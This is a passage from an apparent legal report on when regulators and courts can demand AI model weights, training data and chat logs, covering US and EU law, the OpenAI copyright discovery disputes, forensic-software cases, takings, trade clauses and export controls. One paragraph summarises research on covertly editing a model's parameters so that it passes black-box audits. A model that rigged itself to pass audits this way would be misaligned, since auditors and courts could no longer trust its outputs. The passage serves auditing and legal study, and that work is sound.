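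Revoking the order did not change the Act, so another president could impose a similar duty or try to go further. "Property" could plausibly include a server that holds weights. A person who wilfully refuses to comply risks up to a year in prison. Section 705 also makes it a crime for officials to disclose information that a company supplied in confidence, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods, so anyone who receives a demand should first check that the relevant section is in force.

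The Act came up again in February 2026 in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act to make the company supply its model without those restrictions, and to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. He made the declaration, which Anthropic challenged in court, but did not use the Act to seize control of the model.

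The threat concerned a different part of the law from Biden's reporting duty. That part lets the government require companies to give its orders priority, and lawyers disagreed about whether it also lets the government make a company change its product. If it does, officials could demand a working model for the military's use without an investigation. They would want to keep the model and run it at scale, so supervised inspection would not satisfy them.

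### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would explicitly let the government demand model weights. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill, S. 2938, in September 2025, ten months before the EU adopted its regulation, so BSA's fear that other countries would copy Europe was already out of date. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Section 4 would require developers to provide whatever the programme needs on request, including the system's code, its training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters for the advanced artificial intelligence system".

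Section 4 uses the verb "provide", which suggests delivery more strongly than the EU's "access" does. A developer could argue that making weights available on its own machines counts as providing them, or that a copy is not "necessary to carry out the program", a condition that applies to every item on the list. The bill does not require the department to try documents or ordinary tests first.

A company that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that has only taken steps to start a training run, so the department could ask for the weights of an unfinished model, which may have no safeguards yet.

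S. 2938 mentions classified testing and classified assessments by third parties, but it has no rules on confidentiality or on who may hold the weights, how holders must protect them or when holders must delete them. The Department of Energy has experience with secret material because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and general federal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets. But a developer would still not know whether its weights would sit on an isolated machine in one of those laboratories or on an outside contractor's server. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to test at the developer's premises unless the department can show why that would not work.

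In September 2026, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The two have sponsored more than one AI bill, so this does not establish that S. 2938 in its original form was close to a vote.

By December, attention had moved to three other proposals. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Each would give outsiders a different kind of access to a model.

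The FRONTIER Act relies most on the companies and their auditors. The July version required independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards. An auditor can check a company's safety tests on its premises, so the government need not receive a copy of the weights. The audit rules would determine whether auditors have access to them.

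Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Even if the law let the regulator demand little, the regulator could postpone approval until it had seen enough. A developer might voluntarily hand over a copy of the model to avoid a delay. Clear limits on what the regulator may ask for would protect the developer better than a right to challenge a demand in court, since a lawsuit could last longer than the model stays competitive.

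The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the sponsors' outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Of the three approaches, this one is best suited to inspection, because evaluators working at the company can use its computers and have less reason to take the weights away. They would still need restricted accounts and supervised devices, and a long posting could give them detailed knowledge of the company's defences. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

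### China's filing and disclosure duties

Since March 2022, China has required online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and submit a self-assessment. Under generative AI rules in force since August 2023, public chatbots with similar influence must also file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. During an inspection, a developer must explain the source, size and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithm works, and must provide "necessary" technical and data support. The rules do not mention model weights, but officials could interpret technical support broadly enough to include them, and a company that depends on their approval to operate may struggle to object. Inspectors must keep trade secrets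 and personal information confidential, but the rules do not specify how they must store what they receive.

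## Court-ordered inspection of code, training data and chat logs

Discovery in American civil cases gives a developer's material to its opponent in the lawsuit instead of a regulator, and it usually starts without a judge. The federal rules let either side ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's documents and electronic data. The other side complies or objects, the lawyers negotiate, and a judge decides any remaining disputes. In the large AI cases, a magistrate judge usually rules first, and the losing side can take its objections to the district judge in charge of the case.

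### Relevance, proportionality and secrecy

The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportionate. The judge weighs the likely value of the evidence against the cost of providing it, considering how much is at stake and which side holds the information. Authors suing Meta had requests refused on both grounds. eDiscovery Today's *Request for AI Training Data* (2025) reports that Judge Hixson denied them the raw data behind Meta's datasets for the later stages of training, because it was far bulkier than the finished datasets and probably of little use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also rejected their request for documents about whether Meta's models could produce fiction, because they had not explained why these mattered. Mealey's *AI Copyright Plaintiffs Blocked From Expanded Discovery For 3rd Time* (2025) reports that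 a magistrate judge in a case against Nvidia confined discovery to the Pile, the collection that included pirated books.

Trade secrecy is seldom a complete defence. Courts usually protect the material with a protective order, which the parties typically draft and the judge signs. It limits who may see the material and forbids them to use it outside the case. Under the strictest common label, "attorneys' eyes only", outside lawyers and approved experts may see the material but the client's own staff may not, much like a confidentiality ring in EU proceedings. A judge can punish anyone who breaches the order, but that does not stop hackers from stealing the material. Some judges have recognised this risk. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which the court ordered an AI developer to produce training data and told the parties to file, under seal, an updated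 security protocol to protect the dataset from a breach.

### The room in San Francisco

Authors who sued OpenAI in California agreed to inspect its training data rather than receive a copy. Under the terms reported in Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), the data stayed at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet or network connection. Everyone who reviewed the data had to show identification and sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement. The authors' lawyers and experts could take notes by hand or on a separate computer that OpenAI supplied, but could not copy training data into their notes. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a magistrate judge adopted the protocol.

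The New York Times and other newspapers, which had sued in New York, got a similar arrangement. Their fullest account of it is a motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), which gives only their side. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in a single room in San Francisco, where the publishers could search the data on laptops it provided. The court agreed. Neither of the law firms for the Times and the Daily News had an office in the city, so lawyers and experts flew across the country at the publishers' expense. The publishers now want OpenAI to reimburse them.

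The publishers said they faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI declined to install some of the software the publishers had supplied in advance and shut down searches that were still running. By the time the publishers complained to the court in November, they and their experts had spent over 150 hours searching (Austin, 2024).

On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI had set aside for the publishers. The publishers wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without the folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use them to show where OpenAI had used their articles to build the models.

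In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI instead blames a configuration change that the Times had requested. It says the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, where the publishers should not have been storing their searches, and that nothing was really lost because they could run the searches again. Even by this account, OpenAI's engineers were maintaining a machine that held the publishers' only copy of their work. A backup drive kept in the room under the inspectors' control would have avoided the problem without letting any training data out.

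The larger dispute is over who should have searched the training data. The publishers say they later learned that OpenAI had already built and used tools to find their articles in it, under an internal programme called Project Giraffe. If so, months of work in the sandbox were largely unnecessary. OpenAI replied in August 2026 that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). No ruling on the sanctions motion had been reported by early December.

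Courts do not always make a developer do the searching, even if it knows its own data best. *Magistrate Judge van Keulen denies Plaintiffs' motion* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge refused to make Google identify the plaintiffs' works in datasets it had already produced, so the plaintiffs had to search for them themselves. It is often more secure for the developer to run agreed searches and hand over the results, because nobody else then needs access to the data. But its opponents have to trust those searches, and after the Giraffe dispute they are likely to ask for a way to check them.

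### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users. That evidence was in the chat logs, some of which OpenAI was routinely deleting.

On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang (2025), ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to reconsider the order in June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The duty to keep new chats ended that September. A preservation order gives nobody a copy of the data, but this one made OpenAI accumulate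 conversations that users had wanted deleted, and anyone who broke into OpenAI in those months could have found them.

The parties then argued about how many logs OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for a sample of 120 million and settled for 20 million, reserving the right to seek more. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Wang rejected this on 7 November because a complete analysis also needed the conversations that seemed irrelevant. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A thousand copied articles would suggest frequent copying in a sample of 20,000 chats but rare copying in a sample of 20 million, and a filter that OpenAI designed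 could miss loose paraphrases.

OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds, because the conversations belonged to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that these people were neither asked nor notified. The publishers called the objection a "pretext" in a joint letter to the court (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang relied on two safeguards, the protective order and a de-identification process that would remove or mask names and other private details. On 2 December she declined to change her decision. Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.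 He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. A developer in an American court therefore cannot count on a judge to choose the least intrusive option available.

De-identified chat logs can still reveal who wrote them, because someone who describes a rare illness, a small employer and a divorce can be recognisable without a name. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and New York Times reporters traced one set to a widow in Georgia. The lawyers in the OpenAI case have no reason to identify users, but a thief who stole the logs from them might try.

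Too much masking can also make chat logs hard to use. On 15 December 2025 OpenAI produced the sample with over 19 billion redactions, applied by an AI tool. Wang put this at more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that it still hid some of their names and web addresses. They also say that OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

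OpenAI says it set tight access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant. But more people have since gained access. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million logs to the authors' lawyers, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025). On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

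Most of the 88 million came from a set of 78 million conversations that OpenAI had compiled and de-identified by June 2023, long before it warned the court that de-identifying a sample would be expensive. In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that this set had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers had spent months demanding files that, according to OpenAI, they could already have opened. An inventory of the machine with a one-sentence description of each dataset would have saved both sides a lot of money.

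### Requests for model weights

No public ruling is known to have given a litigant the weights of a frontier model. Many filings in these cases are sealed, and parties can agree on an inspection without a ruling, so a litigant may have received weights without it being reported.

The order that comes closest was made against copyright owners, Disney and other film studios, who are suing the image-generator company Midjourney. Midjourney wanted evidence that the studios train similar tools themselves. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) quotes the order, which required the studios to produce documents "sufficient to show" how they developed or trained image and video generators for consumers on the works in dispute, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". In legal usage, "sufficient to show" means enough to establish a fact,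 rather than everything on the subject. So although the order names weights, a studio could probably comply with a description of the model and a list of what went into it.

The Times made a comparable request of OpenAI in February 2024, asking for documents sufficient to show to what extent, and in what form, its articles exist in the training data or the models. Internal studies of memorisation would show this better than the weights, because nobody can look up an article in the weights.

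Copyright plaintiffs mostly have to prove that a developer copied their work and that the model reproduces it. They can use training data to prove the copying and the model's outputs to prove the reproduction. Such evidence has been enough even when the legal question was about the weights themselves. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of well-known song lyrics, based on evidence that simple prompts made the models reproduce them.

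Outputs are less reliable evidence once a developer has added a filter that blocks copied text, because an answer with no copied text may show only that the filter works. Wang's order for 88 million more logs avoided this problem because those logs predated OpenAI's filter. If no such logs survive, a plaintiff would have a decent argument for testing the model with the filter off. The developer could run that test on its own machines, with the plaintiff's expert choosing the prompts.

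### When liberty depends on the code

A criminal defendant can make a stronger argument for access than the parties in the copyright cases, who are fighting over money. The leading examples concern TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures too small or complex for ordinary methods. It calculates how much more probable the evidence is if a suspect contributed to the mixture than if a stranger did. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), TrueAllele had been used in more than 850 criminal cases, though government laboratories that used it had no access to its source code.

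Corey Pickett was charged with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, and the DNA-analysis software TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. The trial judge refused to let his expert see the code. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the code, along with records of testing, bugs and changes, before a judge decides whether the software is reliable enough to use. When ruling on a request for access, the judge must consider whether it has a rational basis, how specific it is, how a protective order or other means could safeguard the company's property, and anything else peculiar to the case. The court said trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing and "was never meant to justify concealing relevant information" from a defendant.

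The court had evidence that reading code finds mistakes, including a breathalyser's code in which independent reviewers had found significant errors. A review of New York City's DNA software, which prosecutors had used in thousands of cases, also showed that it did not work as intended. The court cited errors in a competing program, STRmix, as well, though STRmix (2021) disputed some of the claims about its software in the case's briefs.

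Three weeks later, a federal judge in Pittsburgh followed *Pickett* in *United States v. Ellis* (W.D. Pa. 2021). Cybergenetics, the maker of TrueAllele, was unwilling to disclose the code, but the judge ordered production and told the parties to agree on how to protect the code and on the "place and manner" of production. According to *Litigating DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022), the protective order covered substantially more than source code.

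*Ellis* is now a weak precedent because in March 2026 the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in Pittsburgh refused a similar request in *United States v. Anderson*. Bove (2026) wrote that the defence could already test the program. The defence had the underlying algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. Five unrelated programs had also given results similar to TrueAllele's. The ruling concerns what the government must disclose to get expert evidence admitted in federal court, so *Pickett* still stands in New Jersey. It also does not rule out a request on other grounds, such as the constitutional duty to hand over favourable evidence.

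Bove's reasoning works well for honest mistakes that affect many results, but less well for a program someone has rigged. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) edited the internal numbers of small prediction models trained on credit, income and rearrest records. They could reverse the decision about almost any chosen person while leaving every other scored prediction unchanged and barely affecting the model's accuracy. An auditor who could only run the edited model would not notice, but one who had the training data and code would. Even the data and code would not expose a developer who trained thousands of honest models and kept the one that gave the convenient answer. By choosing among models this way, the researchers could reverse the decision for 38 per cent of the defendants in their rearrest test while losing at most 1 per cent in accuracy. For one-off forensic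 work, they propose making the analyst commit to a method beforehand, which requires no disclosure of secrets.

A defendant facing evidence from a large AI model could use *Pickett* to ask for more than the model's answers. Experimenting on the trained model and seeing how its developer tested it would be the useful equivalent of reading TrueAllele's code. A court could order those experiments at the developer's premises and still give the defence what it needs, because courts consider how to protect the property under *Pickett*, and the judge in *Ellis* left open where production would take place.

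## Would a demand for frontier weights stand up?

Courts have said very little about demands for model weights, because authorities have seldom made them. A lawyer who drafts or resists one has to predict the outcome from rulings on payroll records, pesticide data and other things that have little in common with a trained model. Five questions cover most of the ground:

1. Do the words of the law cover weights?
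2. Does the authority need them for an inquiry it has stated?
3. Would something less intrusive answer the same question?
4. Does the authority have power over the company that holds them?
5. Does another law forbid the transfer?

Taking them in this order saves work, since there is no need to argue about necessity if a demand fails on its wording. It also helps to go through them twice, first for a demand to hand over a copy of the weights and then for a demand to let officials examine the weights under supervision on the developer's machines, because the first can fail where the second would succeed.

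### Whether the words cover weights

Most investigative powers refer to documents, information, algorithms or source code. Many legal definitions of "document", including the one in Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, cover data stored in any form. To exclude weights, a developer would have to argue from context that the drafters meant only things an official could read. "Information" is broader still, but it usually follows a verb such as "provide", so a developer could argue that describing a model is enough to provide information about it.

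It is less clear whether a power to demand an "algorithm" covers weights. An authority with that power can reasonably argue, as with X's recommender, that the code is of little use without the trained weights. The developer's best reply is that legislators who want weights can name them in the law, as the EU did in 2026.

"Source code" is the weakest basis for demanding weights, because weights are produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, makes the same distinction in copyright law, where weights lack the human authorship that protects code. The EU's 2026 regulation and the US Senate bill S. 2938 both list code and weights separately, which suggests that their drafters considered them different.

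A developer should take a consistent position on whether its weights are source code. If it tells a trade ministry that they are, in order to use a treaty that protects source code, it will struggle to convince a court that a subpoena for source code doesn't cover them.

### Necessity and proportionality in the EU

The EU's Court of Justice gave the standard account of proportionality in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming. A measure must be suitable for its purpose. If several suitable measures exist, the authority must choose the least onerous. The disadvantages the measure causes must not be out of proportion to its aim.

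Investigators have some latitude in showing that a demand is necessary. In Meta's case, the General Court asked only whether the Commission could reasonably suppose that the documents would help. To meet that test for weights, an authority needs to describe an experiment it would run with them, such as retraining the model on a few hundred harmful examples and measuring what the model can then do. "To understand how the model works" is too vague, because a judge could not tell from it why the developer's documentation would be inadequate.

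The duty to choose the least onerous measure is a developer's best argument against handing over a copy, provided the developer offers a real alternative. A company that has refused both a test interface and a supervised visit will have trouble persuading a judge that either would have been enough.

The court would consider the risk of theft when weighing the demand's disadvantages against its aims. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, and losing its most valuable asset would affect both for a developer. But judges tend to assume that officials will respect their duty of secrecy, so the developer needs evidence about where the copy would be stored and who could access it.

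A company has two months to challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, and the challenge does not suspend the decision. To delay compliance, the company must ask for interim measures and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Commercial losses seldom qualify, because they can be compensated with money. The risk of leaked weights is a stronger argument than most, because nobody can recall weights once they leak, though the Commission would answer that the harm is speculative until that happens.

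### The lower American bar

American courts require much less of an agency. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas for records that would show whether they obeyed the law on wages and hours. They argued that the Labor Department first had to prove that the law applied to them. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not require the agency to suspect a violation, and that the question of who was covered could be decided later. An AI developer is also unlikely to defeat a subpoena simply by arguing that its model falls outside the law the agency is enforcing.

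The Court went further in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), after the FTC ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier ruling. It held that a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency may act on nothing more than "official curiosity" about whether a company is obeying the law. But the Court accepted that an investigation could exceed the agency's power by being too sweeping and too unrelated to its subject.

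A demand for weights can easily meet this standard. It is definite if it specifies, for example, "the weights of model X as released on 1 March." It is relevant if the agency is investigating what the model can do, but less clearly relevant if the agency is investigating advertising. Companies can also object that compliance would seriously disrupt their business, but that objection is stronger against a request for ten million emails than against a request for a file that can be copied in under an hour.

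Neither case requires the agency to show that something less intrusive would fail. But a judge who enforces a subpoena can attach conditions. A developer will usually do better to accept that the weights are relevant and propose inspection on its own premises than to contest the subpoena outright.

An agency cannot bypass judges altogether. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police see hotel guest registers on demand, because a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot without a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. If S. 2938 became law, a court would probably require a similar chance to object before the bill's daily fines began.

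### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. This is relevant to weights because, as Musser explains, trade secret law is the only intellectual property law that protects them, and a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their research data, and Congress later allowed the agency to use one company's data when it assessed a competitor's product. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that using Monsanto's data for competitors without compensation would be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while the law promised secrecy. The Court found no taking of data submitted after Congress changed the rules, because Monsanto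 knew the terms when it applied.

Monsanto objected to what the agency did with its data after receiving it. If officials examine weights in confidence and then delete them, the weights stay secret, so the developer would struggle to show that it had lost its property. It would have a much stronger claim if officials published the weights or gave them to a competitor. Even then, it would normally have to sue for compensation afterwards, since the Supreme Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could still do so.

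The takings clause is least useful against theft, which is the danger a developer has most reason to fear. If hackers took the weights from a government server, the government would probably reply that it had taken nothing and that poor security is a matter for negligence law.

Courts have rarely gone further than *Monsanto*. Musser finds only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, over a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their products' ingredients. One judge in the two-judge majority thought that publishing a secret destroys all its value and is therefore a taking without further analysis. The other applied the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the owner's economic loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

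Musser suggests that lawmakers reduce the risk of such challenges by not promising secrecy when they collect information, so that companies have no reason to expect it. This could work for a summary of safety tests, but it would be bad advice for weights, for which a firm promise of secrecy is both the best security and the best legal defence. Another suggestion, sending disputes over compensation to arbitration first, suits weights better. The pesticide law did this, and a law that demanded weights could do the same, although an arbitrator would have to price a frontier model that might be obsolete within a year.

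### xAI's challenge in California

In December 2025 xAI asked a federal court to block AB 2013, the California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The company said the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, violated the right to free speech, and was too vague.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separated xAI's property argument into a claim that California was appropriating its trade secrets outright and an alternative claim that the law damaged their value so badly that it amounted to a taking under *Penn Central*. Hattingh doubted both before the court ruled, because a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how, and because xAI had developed its methods when new regulation was foreseeable. Hattingh thought the law was harder to defend where it applied retroactively to models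 released since 2022, because a company cannot undo a release.

On 4 March 2026 the court refused to suspend the law. It accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*). xAI had not shown which secrets the summary would reveal. The judge also thought xAI might succeed on its free speech claim but was not likely to.

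xAI appealed. On 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the decision, and the court had published no ruling ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A developer resisting a demand for weights would avoid xAI's difficulty, because it could point to a particular file, list the few employees who can reach it and explain what a competitor would gain from it. But if the regulator kept the weights confidential, the developer could not object to publication, as xAI does. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest that California invokes, which would make confidential access the milder alternative to publication. The appeal is unlikely to settle anything about weights directly, because AB 2013 does not require companies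 to publish weights or source code, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) points out in defending the law.

### When the weights are in another country

An authority may have power over a company without being able to enter the building where the weights are. States generally need the host country's consent to carry out inspections on its territory, so a European official would need US consent to search a data centre in Oregon. A written order does not require entry, because the company has to fetch the material itself.

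In April 2024 the European Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' mailboxes that were stored in China. Nuctech asked the EU courts to suspend the demand, saying that Chinese law prevented it from complying. The judges refused in interim rulings in 2024 and 2025. They did not accept that storing the data in China put it beyond the Commission's powers, and they were not persuaded that Chinese law made compliance impossible. An American developer with a European subsidiary should expect the same scepticism, though it could argue that Nuctech's local staff used the mailboxes, whereas its own European staff have never had access to the weights.

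In Britain, the answer depends on the statute behind the demand. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, demanded documents from KBR, an American engineering company, by handing the demand to an executive who had come to London for a meeting. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the office's power did not extend to documents that a foreign company held abroad. In January 2024 the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about competition law, allowing the Competition and Markets Authority to demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW's and Volkswagen's British businesses.

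The EU's AI Act leaves less room for argument. It covers developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and requires those outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The representative must keep the technical documentation and cooperate with the AI Office but does not have to hold the weights. The Commission can penalise a developer that refuses access, but it cannot retrieve the weights itself.

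### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Several trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code from each other's companies. Negotiators wanted to stop countries from making companies hand over technology as a condition of entering their markets. The agreements vary in how much discretion they leave regulators.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars governments from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using software. Regulators and courts may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding if they protect it against unauthorised disclosure. An ordinary subpoena in a fraud inquiry would fit that exception. S. 2938 is less likely to fit, because it would require every covered developer, including a Canadian one,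 to hand over code on request before releasing a system.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024, has a similar ban but no general exception for regulators. The ban is narrower, however, covering only mass-market software and excluding software used for critical infrastructure. A closed frontier model may not count as mass-market software, since the public uses it as a service and never receives a copy.

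Article 207 of the EU's trade agreement with Britain has the broadest ban, because it is not limited to conditions of sale. It exempts courts, competition authorities, and regulators that protect the public's safety online, but not data protection authorities. Financial supervisors may be able to rely on the agreement's separate exception for measures that protect financial stability.

It is unsettled whether any of these clauses covers weights. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps, which describes a training program much better than the weights it produces. When the United States restricted exports of weights in 2025, it classed them as "technology", not "software". But a government that could demand weights would get what the negotiators wanted to protect, so a panel that read the clauses by their purpose might include them. The narrower reading seems more likely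 to prevail, because the negotiators extended the clauses beyond source code to algorithms and could have extended them further.

These clauses bind governments, and a developer generally cannot enforce them in a domestic court, so it would have to persuade its own government to complain. American support for such clauses has also weakened. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for one in World Trade Organization talks, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

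### Export controls

Sending weights to a regulator in another country is an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also be an export, known as a "deemed export". A developer that complied with a European order could therefore violate American law.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created a new export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. The rule was more lenient towards 18 allied countries and territories. Belgium was among them, but Luxembourg, where the European Commission has data centres, was not. The legality of delivering weights to the Commission might therefore have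 depended on whether they went to Belgium or Luxembourg.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. For about 18 months, a developer that sent covered weights abroad without the required authorisation would therefore have broken the rule, even though it was not being enforced. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the rule. It also deleted the export classification for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Restrictions on embargoed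 countries and military users remain, but they would not normally affect a European regulator.

The government can still restrict a single model at short notice. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Claude Fable 5, its new public model, and Mythos 5, a more capable one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the letter required a licence to export either model to any foreign person. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

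Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had agreed to security commitments.

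An order like this would obstruct a foreign regulator more than the 2025 rule did, because it covers use of a model as well as transfer of its weights. Inspection is normally the way around objections to handing over a copy, but it would need a licence too. An EU official who flew to San Francisco to run supervised tests on Anthropic's computers would still be a foreign national. The US and the EU avoided a conflict in June only because the Commission's powers over frontier models did not begin until 2 August.

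Lawyers questioned whether using a hosted model is an export, but sending the weights abroad would much more clearly be one. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that the order showed how allied users can lose a frontier model overnight. A regulator can lose access just as suddenly, halfway through an evaluation.

A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments should apply for an American licence at once and show the European authority the application and any refusal. Fines under the AI Act require intent or negligence, and a company that asked for permission and did not get it has a good argument that it showed neither. The Commission could also appoint American experts to test the model in the United States and send back only their findings, unless the American order covered the findings too.

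### One model, four authorities

Suppose an American developer keeps every copy of its weights in Oregon and sells a chatbot throughout the EU from a subsidiary in Dublin, whose staff cannot access the weights. Four authorities demand the weights in turn. The three trade agreements don't help the developer, because none is between the United States and the EU.

The European Commission's competition officials suspect that the chatbot recommends the developer's own shopping service over better offers. Their power to demand "all necessary information" might cover weights, but the demand would probably fail on necessity, because officials can establish the bias by asking the chatbot thousands of shopping questions and comparing its answers with prices elsewhere. If they worry that it treats testers differently, they can ask for a sample of real conversations.

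Ireland's Data Protection Commission has received complaints that the chatbot reveals home addresses, but the developer says its model contains no personal data. If the developer is wrong, the weights are personal data and the authority's power covers them directly. If the developer is right, the authority still needs a way to check the claim. Output filters could hide what the model has memorised, so the authority has a sound reason to test it without them. An expert could do that on the developer's machines, so a demand for supervised access is likely to survive a challenge, but a demand for a copy of the weights is unlikely to survive one.

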